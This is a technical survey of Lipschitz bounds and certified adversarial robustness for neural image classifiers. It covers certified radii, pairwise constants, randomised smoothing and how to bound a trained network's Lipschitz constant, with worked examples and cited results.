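# Lipschitz bounds and certified adversarial robustness: how network design and training objective set sensitivity to perturbation

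## Adversarial perturbations and what a certificate guarantees

Certified adversarial robustness is the area of machine learning that studies classifiers whose predictions come with a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the predicted class. One way to obtain such a proof is through a Lipschitz bound, a number that limits how much a network's outputs can change relative to a change in its input. Most research concerns image classification on a few public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

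The network in an image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, x, and computes a score for each class. The classifier then predicts the class with the highest score. The scores change continuously with x, but the predicted class stays the same within each region of the input space and changes only at the decision boundary between regions, where the two highest scores tie. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the next highest score, so it falls to zero at that boundary.

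*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that the boundary lies unexpectedly close to ordinary images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it to a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They could only approximate the smallest change, but for every network and sample they studied, they found a change that a person can hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in which a digital image usually stores brightness.

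Testing a network with random noise is a poor way to judge its vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits nearly unreadable, and still measured 51% accuracy. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why adversarial perturbations have a much larger effect than random ones. They considered a linear score, which is a weighted sum of n pixel values with weights of average magnitude m. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random changes mostly cancel in the same sum. The argument doesn't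 require a deep network, so it shows that simple linear classifiers are vulnerable too.

### Measuring a perturbation

A guarantee about "small" changes requires a way to measure their size. The usual measures are the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the perturbation δ, the list of differences between the altered image and the original. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute difference. The inputs within a distance ε of x form a ball around x, and which images the ball contains depends on the norm.

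Work on Lipschitz bounds commonly uses an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Within this radius, an adversary could change one value by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or a hundred values by 3.6 steps each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the adversary could change 1,296 of them by one step each. Such changes are very slight to the eye. For larger images, researchers also report a radius of 1, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes as enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

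Radii in different norms can't be compared directly. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one step gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1/255 but an ℓ2 distance of about 0.217, which is outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 (about 0.141). Changing a single value by 36 steps puts the image on the edge of that ℓ2 ball but far outside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255. Norms only approximate what a real adversary might do to an image.

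### Robustness, certificates and three kinds of accuracy

A classifier is robust at x with radius ε if it predicts the same class for every input within distance ε of x. The largest such radius is the distance from x to the decision boundary, and computing it exactly for a neural network is generally intractable. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on that distance, and it may be much smaller than the distance itself.

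A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, if a model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer at prediction time, which would make the classifier unnecessary. As an extreme example, a program that answers "cat" to every image has an infinite certified radius everywhere, but it is right only 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes.

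For this reason the standard measure counts an input only if the classifier gets it right. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius ε is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under whatever attacks the evaluators tried. Between the last two lies the quantity of real interest, the true robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and at which it is in fact robust with radius ε. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write the relation as

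CRA ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The left inequality holds because every input with a proof that reaches ε is robust, though some robust inputs have no such proof. The right one holds because a robust input survives every attack within the ball. Some vulnerable inputs also survive because the attack failed to find a perturbation that changes the prediction.

Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly, 620 of these have a certified radius of at least ε, and the best available attack flips 130 of the 850. The true robust accuracy then lies between 62% and 72%, because the other 100 images are neither certified nor flipped. For a fixed model, stronger attacks can only lower the upper bound, and tighter proofs can only raise the lower one. The bounds are valid only if both refer to the same model, norm, radius and test inputs. Brau and colleagues report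 that the best empirical result on CIFAR-10 is 74%, and none of it is certified, so comparing it directly with another model's CRA would set an upper estimate against a lower one.

Robustness and certifiability are also logically independent, as Brau and colleagues stress. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier, which separates two classes by the sign of w·x + b, is easy to certify but may be easy to fool. The ℓ2 distance from x to its boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, so one division gives an exact certificate, but that distance may be tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of clean images. When they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.25, it erred on 99%.

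### The Lipschitz constant

A function F has a Lipschitz bound L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L such that F never magnifies the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L. In one dimension, it is the steepest slope. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is 1/4, so moving the input by 0.2 changes the output by at most 0.05. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line because it keeps getting steeper, but between 0 and 1 its constant is 2.

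The sigmoid also illustrates the difference between a Lipschitz constant and an upper bound on it. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier literature gave the sigmoid's constant as 1. That is a valid bound, but it is four times the true constant of 1/4. A certified radius is the margin divided by the bound, with a further factor that depends on the norm, so a loose bound shrinks the radius in proportion. The bound applies to the network's scores, not to the predicted class, which jumps at the decision boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant.

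Szegedy and colleagues brought this idea to neural networks in the same paper that named adversarial examples. They treated a network as a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. If the first layer can magnify a perturbation at most L₁ times and the second at most L₂ times, the two together can magnify it at most L₁ × L₂ times, and multiplying the bounds for all the layers gives a bound for the whole network. For the eight AlexNet layers that have weights, they computed bounds between 2.75 and 11. The product of these eight bounds, which leaves out the normalisation layers, is about 790,000.

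Brau and colleagues present this as a preliminary explanation of adversarial examples. The explanation is weak because the product of the layers' bounds is only an upper bound, and the layers need not all amplify the same perturbation by their maximum amount. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, but small bounds guarantee that none can appear. They suggested penalising the bounds during training, and the Lipschitz approach to certification grew from their observation about small bounds.

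### Four ways to defend a classifier

Adversarial training is the main alternative that doesn't provide a proof. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it up as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation within the ball that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce the loss on that perturbed input. If the inner problem could be solved exactly, a small loss would amount to a guarantee. In practice, projected gradient descent approximates the solution by repeatedly stepping in the direction that increases the loss and returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

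Mądry and colleagues gave a serious argument that the approximation is good. The attack kept reaching nearly the same loss from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. They also conceded that isolated, far worse perturbations could exist, which is why adversarial training yields no certificate. Cohen and colleagues recount that stronger attacks later broke many other defences supported only by experiments.

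Formal verification leaves the network unchanged and tries to determine whether its prediction is robust for one input and one radius. A complete verifier always reaches an answer, and it produces a counterexample if the prediction is not robust. This problem is NP-complete for networks built on ReLU, a common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. According to Cohen and colleagues, complete verifiers had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations as of 2019. Incomplete verifiers solve a relaxed version of the problem that is easier, but they may return "unknown" for a robust input. Brau and colleagues judge even these too slow for real-time use.

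Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one that returns whichever class the original picks most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the image. To certify an input, Cohen and colleagues first ran 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh copies to obtain a lower confidence limit p on its share of the votes. If p exceeds one half, the certified ℓ2 radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution; otherwise the procedure abstains. The method's main attraction is that it assumes nothing about the underlying network. But because p is estimated from a sample, there is a chance (0.1% in their experiments) that the procedure returns a radius that does not hold. The sample size also limits the certified radius, which stays just under 4σ even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class.

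A Lipschitz-bounded network's guarantee comes from how the network is built. Once a bound for the whole network is known, the margin from a single ordinary prediction is enough to compute the certified radius, without a solver or sampling.

| Approach | Does it give a guarantee? | Of what kind? | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No | – | One pass through the network |
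| Formal verification | Yes, when the verifier reaches a proof | Deterministic | A separate solver run for each input and radius; grows steeply with network size |
| Randomised smoothing | Yes, unless it abstains | Holds with high probability | About 100,000 passes with a certificate: 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 on ImageNet in the tests of Cohen and colleagues; 0.15 seconds for a 100-copy ImageNet prediction without one |
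| Lipschitz-bounded network | Yes | Deterministic | One pass through the network |

The last row of the table looks better than it should because the table omits the extra training effort and lost accuracy that come with the constraint. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues considered global Lipschitz bounds very loose on expressive networks, and smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet. That gap has narrowed. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz-bounded networks of one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and reported CRA up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models at a radius of 1.

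A network needs a Lipschitz bound from the start, because the scores of an ordinary network are almost useless for judging its robustness. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers around the same CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but an ℓ2 perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its scores never change by more than its input does, had a certified radius of about 0.24.

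## Computing the certified radius from the margin and the Lipschitz constant

A limit on how fast the margin can shrink as the input changes lets us convert the margin into a certified radius. Suppose a network's scores F have Lipschitz bound L, and the network predicts class c at input x with margin M(x). A perturbation can change the prediction only if it reduces this margin to zero. L bounds how far the full vector of scores can move for a perturbation of a given size, so the radius also depends on how much of that movement can reduce the difference between two scores.

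### The theorem and its proof

The result holds for any ℓp norm (add up the absolute entries, each raised to the power p, and take the p-th root), provided that the same norm measures the inputs and the list of scores. Each p has a partner q that satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The partner of 2 is 2, and the partner of ∞ is 1. If L is a Lipschitz bound in this norm, the prediction at x stays the same under every perturbation δ with

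‖δ‖_p < M(x) / (2^(1/q) · L).

The proof, which follows Luo and colleagues, takes one rival class j at a time. Let g_j = F_c − F_j be the lead of c over j, and let e_c be the list with a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. The change in the lead is then

g_j(x + δ) − g_j(x) = (e_c − e_j) · (F(x + δ) − F(x)).

By Hölder's inequality, the product u · v of two lists is at most ‖u‖_q · ‖v‖_p in absolute value. Let u = e_c − e_j and v = F(x + δ) − F(x), so that the lead over j changes by u · v. The entries of u are one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros, so its ℓq norm is (1 + 1)^(1/q) = 2^(1/q). The ℓp norm of v is at most L · ‖δ‖_p because L is a Lipschitz bound. The lead over j therefore shrinks by at most 2^(1/q) · L · ‖δ‖_p. It was at least M(x) to begin with, since the margin is the smallest of the leads. If ‖δ‖_p is below the stated limit, every lead is still positive at x + δ and c still has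 the highest score.

Under the ℓ2 norm the factor is √2, as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama showed in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). If the winner's score falls by a and the rival's score rises by b, the Lipschitz bound requires a² + b² ≤ (L · ‖δ‖₂)², so a + b is largest when a = b, which gives √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. Under the ℓ∞ norm a and b can each be as large as L · ‖δ‖, so the factor is 2. Under the ℓ1 norm their sum can be at most L · ‖δ‖, so the factor is 1.

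The inequality in the theorem is strict because the two highest scores may tie at a distance of exactly M(x) / (√2 · L), and the prediction then depends on how the program breaks ties. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, therefore require a margin greater than √2 · L · ε. Brau and colleagues allow equality, which is correct only if ties go to the original class.

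Mishandled ties have produced a security hole in a real certifier. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that the certification program accompanying *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) certified any input whose scores were all equal, although such an input has a margin of 0 and no certified radius. An adversary who knows the weights can use gradient descent to look for an input with all scores at zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, and the program certified them at any radius.

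### What the formula rewards

The norm is ℓ2 from here on unless stated otherwise. A 1-Lipschitz network that scores a photograph 0.90 for cat, 0.55 for dog and less for everything else has a margin of 0.35 and a certified radius of 0.35 / √2 ≈ 0.247. Its prediction is certified at the usual radius of 36/255 (0.141) but not at 72/255 (0.282). A network with L = 10 and a margin of 1.5 has more than four times the margin, but its radius is only 1.5 / (10√2) ≈ 0.106, so its prediction is not certified at either radius. It would need a margin of about 2.0 to reach 36/255, compared with 0.20 for the 1-Lipschitz network.

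Multiplying all scores by a positive constant k leaves the certified radius unchanged, because the margin becomes k · M(x), the Lipschitz constant becomes k · L, and k cancels. The decision boundary doesn't move either, since scores that tie before the multiplication also tie after it. However, the network's reported confidence changes. With two classes, multiplying the scores by ten raises a margin of 0.35 to 3.5 and the winner's softmax probability from 59% to 97%. The certified radius is the same in both cases, so a large margin is evidence of robustness only relative to L.

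A large margin does not guarantee robustness. The ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues tested lost its margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07, an average loss of about 146 per unit of distance. By the theorem, a margin can shrink by at most √2 · L per unit, so every valid Lipschitz bound for this network's scores must be at least 146 / √2, or about 103. The 1-Lipschitz model's certified radius of about 0.24 corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

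### A constant for each pair of classes

The theorem treats every rival alike, as if the network could always spend its whole movement on lowering the winner's score and raising that rival's. Often it can't, because the scores of two similar classes tend to rise and fall together. It's better to bound the lead itself. If L_cj is a Lipschitz bound for the difference F_c − F_j, the certified radius is the smallest value of

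(F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / L_cj

over all rivals j. The factor 2^(1/q) disappears, because each L_cj already refers to a difference of two scores.

These constants are easy to obtain when the last layer is linear. The encoder is the part of the network before that layer, and w_c and w_j are the last layer's weight rows for classes c and j. The lead is the dot product of w_c − w_j with the encoder's output, plus a constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore use L_cj = L_enc · ‖w_c − w_j‖₂, where L_enc is an upper bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Tobler and colleagues use the same formula, with the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms as L_enc. A network with ten classes has 45 of these pairwise constants and one with a thousand classes has 499,500, but they don't depend on the input, so a program can compute them once and store them.

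For example, suppose a 1-Lipschitz encoder has two outputs and the last layer has the rows (3, 0.4) for cat, (3, −0.4) for dog and (−3, 0) for truck. For an image with the representation (0.183, 0.25), the scores are 0.65 for cat, 0.45 for dog and −0.55 for truck, so cat leads dog by 0.20 and truck by 1.20.

| Way of bounding the lead | Radius against dog | Radius against truck | Certified radius |
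|---|---|---|---|
| One constant for all scores, times √2 | 0.20 / 7.35 = 0.027 | 1.20 / 7.35 = 0.163 | 0.027 |
| Sum of the two classes' separate constants | 0.20 / 6.05 = 0.033 | 1.20 / 6.03 = 0.199 | 0.033 |
| Constant of the pair's difference | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.250 | 1.20 / 6.01 = 0.200 | 0.200 |

The large first weight raises the cat and dog scores equally, so it can't affect which is higher. The pairwise constant leaves it out, and the certified radius grows sevenfold. The class with the second-highest score need not be the one that limits the radius. Here dog scores second, but a smaller perturbation could change the classification to truck. Leino and colleagues start from the sum of separate constants, which assumes that the winning score falls and the rival score rises by the maximum at the same time. They call this conservative and give the pairwise version as the tighter alternative.

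The pairwise radius is never smaller than the radius from a single constant if both use the same encoder bound. The row difference w_c − w_j is the transposed weight matrix applied to e_c − e_j, so its length is at most √2 times the matrix's spectral norm. The two radii are equal when the rows are perpendicular and have length 1, because every difference then has length √2 and the spectral norm is 1. Pairwise constants can improve the proof, but they don't change the network or its decision boundary.

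### From the representation back to the input

The same reasoning works for nonlinear heads. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, state it for any encoder φ and any head. If φ magnifies distances from x by at most a factor of L, and the head predicts the same class for every representation within ε of φ(x), then the whole classifier is robust at x with radius ε/L.

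The proof takes two steps. If x′ lies within ε/L of x, its representation lies within L · ε/L = ε of φ(x). The head therefore predicts the same class for both. Khan and colleagues call the theorem "somewhat trivial", but it is useful because it lets one choose a head whose radius is easy to compute and then deal with the encoder separately. It also requires less of the encoder than a global Lipschitz bound does, because the proof only needs the bound to hold between x and inputs within ε/L of it.

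Their own head stores one or more typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and picks the class of the prototype nearest to φ(x). Let d⁺ be the distance to the nearest prototype of the predicted class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If the representation moves by r, then by the triangle inequality d⁺ grows by at most r and d⁻ shrinks by at most r. The gap d⁻ − d⁺ therefore shrinks by at most 2r, so the head is robust up to ε = (d⁻ − d⁺)/2. For example, if d⁺ = 1, d⁻ = 3 and L = 4, then ε = 1 and the radius in the input space is ε/L = 0.25.

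Reducing L increases the radius ε/L only if training keeps the classes apart. Khan and colleagues point out that a tighter constraint on the encoder also pulls the representations together, which shrinks the distances that determine ε. For example, halving every representation, prototypes included, halves both L and ε and leaves ε/L unchanged, just as rescaling the scores did.

The theorem also guarantees robustness only if the Lipschitz condition holds. Khan and colleagues train their encoder by adding random noise to each training image and penalising the network when the representation moves too far. This discourages violations of the Lipschitz condition at the sampled points but doesn't rule them out elsewhere, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical rather than certified.

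### Using gradients near the input

A global Lipschitz bound must hold everywhere, including at points that no perturbation of x can reach. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, considered this a serious flaw. They argued that an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and sharp transitions between them. The transitions determine the global constant, even if x is in a flat region far from them.

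Their bound looks only at gradients inside a ball of radius R around x. For scores with continuous derivatives, the lead at x + δ equals the lead at x plus the integral of its slope along the straight line between the two points. Hölder's inequality limits that slope, per unit of ℓp distance, to the ℓq norm of the gradient of F_c − F_j. If G_j(R) is the largest such norm anywhere in the ball, rival j can't catch up within a distance of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / G_j(R). The argument says nothing about perturbations that leave the ball, so the radius can't exceed R. Since it works for every R, one may choose the best:

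radius = the maximum over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / G_j(R) }.

Shrinking R may reduce the largest gradient in the ball, but the certified radius can't exceed R. Increasing R raises that limit but can bring in steeper points, which lower the ratio of the lead to the maximum slope. For example, take a single input x and two classes whose lead is 1 − x². The lead is 1 at x = 0 and falls to zero at a distance of 1. The slope at y has magnitude 2|y|, which has no global bound, so the theorem from the start of this section gives no certified radius. Within a distance R of zero, however, the slope is at most 2R. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of R and 1/(2R). It is largest at R = 1/√2, where it is about 0.71, compared with the true distance of 1.

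For a linear classifier, the gradients are the same everywhere, so R plays no role and the bound equals the exact distance to the boundary. For neural networks, G_j(R) is difficult to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a formula for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and noted that the amount of computation increases rapidly with further layers. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than those from the global method of Szegedy and colleagues. That figure doesn't isolate the benefit of using local bounds, because the comparison also replaces separate constants for each class with constants for pairs of classes, and a layer-by-layer product with a direct calculation.

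Leino and colleagues answered the objection to global constants with a theorem. If a two-class classifier is certifiable with local constants at radius ε on every point of some finite set, then there exists another classifier that makes the same predictions on those points and is certifiable there with a single global constant.

The proof starts from the fact that any two points in the set with different predictions lie more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would be within ε of both and would have to receive both predictions. Now classify every input by the nearest point in the set, and let z be any location on the resulting boundary. The nearest points on the two sides are equally far from z, so for any point x in the set, some point b with the opposite label is at least as close to z as x is. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to b is at most twice the distance from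 x to z. Since x and b are more than 2ε apart, x is more than ε from the boundary. Let the new score be the distance to this boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It never changes faster than the input moves, and its absolute value exceeds ε at every point in the set.

This removes the objection in principle, but the theorem covers only a fixed, finite set and doesn't guarantee that the new classifier does well on anything else. A nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels is a poor image classifier because straight-line distance between images is only weakly related to their class, which is why Khan and colleagues use an encoder. Leino and colleagues concede that training may not find such a network, and that the computed global bound may be too loose even when the true constant is small enough.

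Measurements by Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest that the second concession matters most. They split the shortfall of the certified radius into three parts: the computed bound may exceed the global constant, the global constant may exceed the local one, and the radius computed from the local constant may still be smaller than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They estimated the factor by which each part shrinks the radius for a small convolutional network.

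| Training | Computed bound against global constant | Global against local constant | Local-constant radius against nearest adversarial example found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.9 | 1.13 | 1.82 |
| Lipschitz-margin training, which adds the certificate to the loss | 1.42 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

The figures are rough, since Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find and the distances from a single attack, DeepFool. In the ordinary network, almost all of the loss came from the computed bound, and switching from the global to the local constant would have recovered only about 13%. Its median certified radius was 0.012, while the median adversarial perturbation found with DeepFool was 0.97. After Lipschitz-margin training, the median certified radius was 1.02, larger than the median perturbation found for the ordinary network.

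### When the radius equals the true distance

The score in the proof by Leino and colleagues is the best possible for its boundary, which is simple to explain with two classes. Let F = F₁ − F₂, so that the boundary is the set where F = 0 and |F(x)| is the margin. Suppose F itself is 1-Lipschitz, and let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest boundary point. Moving from x to that point changes F by |F(x)|, and this change can't exceed the distance travelled. The certified radius |F(x)| is therefore at most d(x), and equals it only if |F| falls at the maximum rate of 1 all the way to the boundary.

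Where the gradient of F has a norm below 1, the score changes more slowly than the distance to the boundary, so the certified radius is smaller than that distance. If the slope averages 0.4 on the way to a boundary 1 unit away, the certified radius is 0.4, and the method fails to prove the remaining 0.6 of robustness. Brau and colleagues give the condition for avoiding this loss. If F is smooth and its gradient has norm exactly 1 in a region around the boundary, F equals the signed distance to the boundary in that region. They call models with this property signed distance classifiers, and the certified radius of such a model is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

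Training can therefore enlarge a certified radius in two ways. It can move the boundary away from the data, which makes the classifier more robust. It can also steepen a score that rises more slowly than the Lipschitz bound allows, which only brings the certified radius closer to the classifier's existing robustness. The second method can't improve the certificate of a signed distance classifier, but such a classifier may still be fragile because its boundary can run close to the data.

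### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

Randomised smoothing places no constraint on the original classifier, but averaging its predictions over noise limits how fast the result can change as the input changes. Let p_A(x) be the probability that the original classifier outputs A when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to x. Brau and colleagues use the fact that Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ for any original classifier, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

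A classifier with a flat boundary shows where the constant 1/σ comes from. If x lies at a distance t from the boundary on the A side, the noisy copy stays on that side with probability Φ(t/σ). The transformed probability is then t/σ, which rises by exactly 1/σ per unit of distance. For other classifiers, the transformed probability can change in more complicated ways, but never faster than this.

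The rest is the argument about leads. Take the transformed probabilities as scores, and let B be the class with the second-highest probability. Each score changes by at most 1/σ per unit, so the lead of A over B changes by at most 2/σ, and the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The factor is 2 rather than √2 because the bound holds for each score separately, not for the list of scores as a whole. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. If only p_A is known, p_B could be as large as 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula then reduces to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is 0.64 in this example. This is the radius that Cohen and colleagues certify.

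Without the transformation, the certified radius would be at most about 1.25σ, even if the votes were unanimous. The untransformed probability is also Lipschitz, with a constant of about 0.4/σ, but it can't exceed 1, so A's lead over B can't either. On the transformed scale, the score keeps growing as the probability approaches 1, so the radius can too.

For an ordinary network, computing the margin takes one forward pass, and the hard part is finding a usable L. With a smoothed classifier, the constant is known exactly from σ, but the probabilities that make up the margin have to be estimated from votes.

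## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of an already trained network

Most networks are trained in the ordinary way, without regard to certification. Anyone who has the weights can still compute a Lipschitz bound and divide the margin by it.

### The product bound

The product bound multiplies the bounds of a network's layers, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet. It is valid because, for a layer f followed by a layer g, with bounds L_f and L_g, and any two inputs x and x′,

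‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − x′‖.

A linear layer computes Wx + b. The shift b cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant under the ℓ2 norm is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂. ReLU has a constant of 1, so for a network of K linear layers with ReLU between them, the product bound is ‖W_K‖₂ × … × ‖W₁‖₂. Other activations can increase this bound. Luo and colleagues give a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so twelve GELU layers multiply the bound by more than four.

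Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, extended the product to any computation that a deep learning library can differentiate. Their algorithm, AutoLip, goes through the operations in order. At each one, it multiplies the bound of each incoming quantity by the operation's largest possible derivative with respect to that quantity, then adds the results. It finds no finite bound when an operation multiplies two unbounded quantities that both depend on the input, as standard attention layers do.

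A residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a small stack of layers. By the triangle inequality, its outputs for inputs x and x′ differ by at most (1 + Lip(g)) · ‖x − x′‖, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + Lip(g). In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) point out that this bound is tight only if g moves the output in the same direction as the most amplified perturbation. They consider this unlikely because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. For example, if g rotates its input by a right angle, Lip(g) is 1 and the bound is 2, but the block stretches every distance by only √2. After twenty such blocks, the bound is about a million, while the true constant is 1,024.

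Luo and colleagues also give a formula for networks with arbitrary skip connections, which multiplies the constants along each path from input to output and adds the products. For a chain of blocks, expanding the block-by-block product gives exactly this sum. Multiplying block by block therefore saves computation but gives the same bound, although Luo and colleagues describe it as significantly tighter.

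### Power iteration

Computing all the singular values of an m × m matrix takes time proportional to m³. The product bound needs only the largest one, and power iteration approximates it with repeated multiplications:

1. Choose a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Wv and divide it by its length.
3. Compute Wᵀu, divide it by its length and use the result as the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as needed, then return ‖Wv‖₂.

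Each round multiplies v by WᵀW and rescales it. The multiplication scales the component of v along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value, so v turns towards the direction that W stretches most. For the diagonal matrix W = diag(2, 1) and a starting v halfway between the axes, the estimate is 1.581 before the first round, 1.955 after it and 1.997 after the second. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are close together. The estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate, which is unsafe for certification.

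A convolution is also a linear map, but its matrix is usually too large to write down. A layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels in and out has 36,864 weights. On a 32 × 32 grid, it maps 65,536 numbers to 65,536 others, so its full matrix has 4.3 billion entries. Scaman and Virmaux avoid building the matrix. If f is the layer, the gradient of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖² with respect to v is WᵀWv, which any deep learning library can compute. Each round of power iteration replaces v with this gradient and rescales it. The method works for every layer of the form Wx + b.

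### Why the product is loose

A network with two inputs can have a first layer diag(2, 0.5), a ReLU and a second layer diag(0.5, 2). Both matrices have a spectral norm of 2, so the product of the norms bounds the Lipschitz constant by 4. But the first output is 0.5 · ReLU(2x₁) = ReLU(x₁), and the second is 2 · ReLU(0.5x₂) = ReLU(x₂), so the whole network is a ReLU, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The two layers stretch perturbations along different axes, so no perturbation is doubled by both.

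Stacking copies of this network, with a ReLU between them, leaves the function unchanged, but each added copy multiplies the product bound by 4. Five copies have ten linear layers, a true Lipschitz constant of 1 and a product bound of 1,024.

Trained networks have the same problem in a less extreme form. Scaman and Virmaux show that the product is exact only if each activation layer maps the direction of the previous matrix's largest output onto the direction that the next matrix stretches most. A ReLU can do little to align these directions because it only passes or blocks each unit's signal. If the two directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction far more than all others, even the best choice of active units transmits only 1/π of the maximum. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the product would be too large by a factor of π⁴, or about 97. Scaman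 and Virmaux present this as an idealised case because the directions in a trained network are not independent.

They then measured the gap on small networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With only two inputs, they could closely approximate the true constant by searching a fine grid for the steepest point.

| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid | Product bound ÷ slope |
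|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

From four layers to ten, the network's steepest slope grew less than threefold, while the product bound grew almost six-hundredfold.

Scaman and Virmaux's improvement, SeqLip, splits the network at its activation layers and finds, for each neighbouring pair of matrices, the combination of active and inactive units that stretches perturbations most. In the two-layer example it returns the exact constant, 1. Checking every combination is feasible only up to about 20 units per layer. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux used a greedy search, which may miss the worst combination, so its result is not a proven bound. On AlexNet, the product bound was 36 million and the greedy search gave 5.5 million.

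### Exact computation is NP-hard

Scaman and Virmaux also proved that the constant can't be computed exactly and efficiently unless P = NP. They showed that, given two weight matrices and a number ℓ, it is NP-hard to decide whether the two-layer ReLU network with those weights has a Lipschitz constant of at most ℓ.

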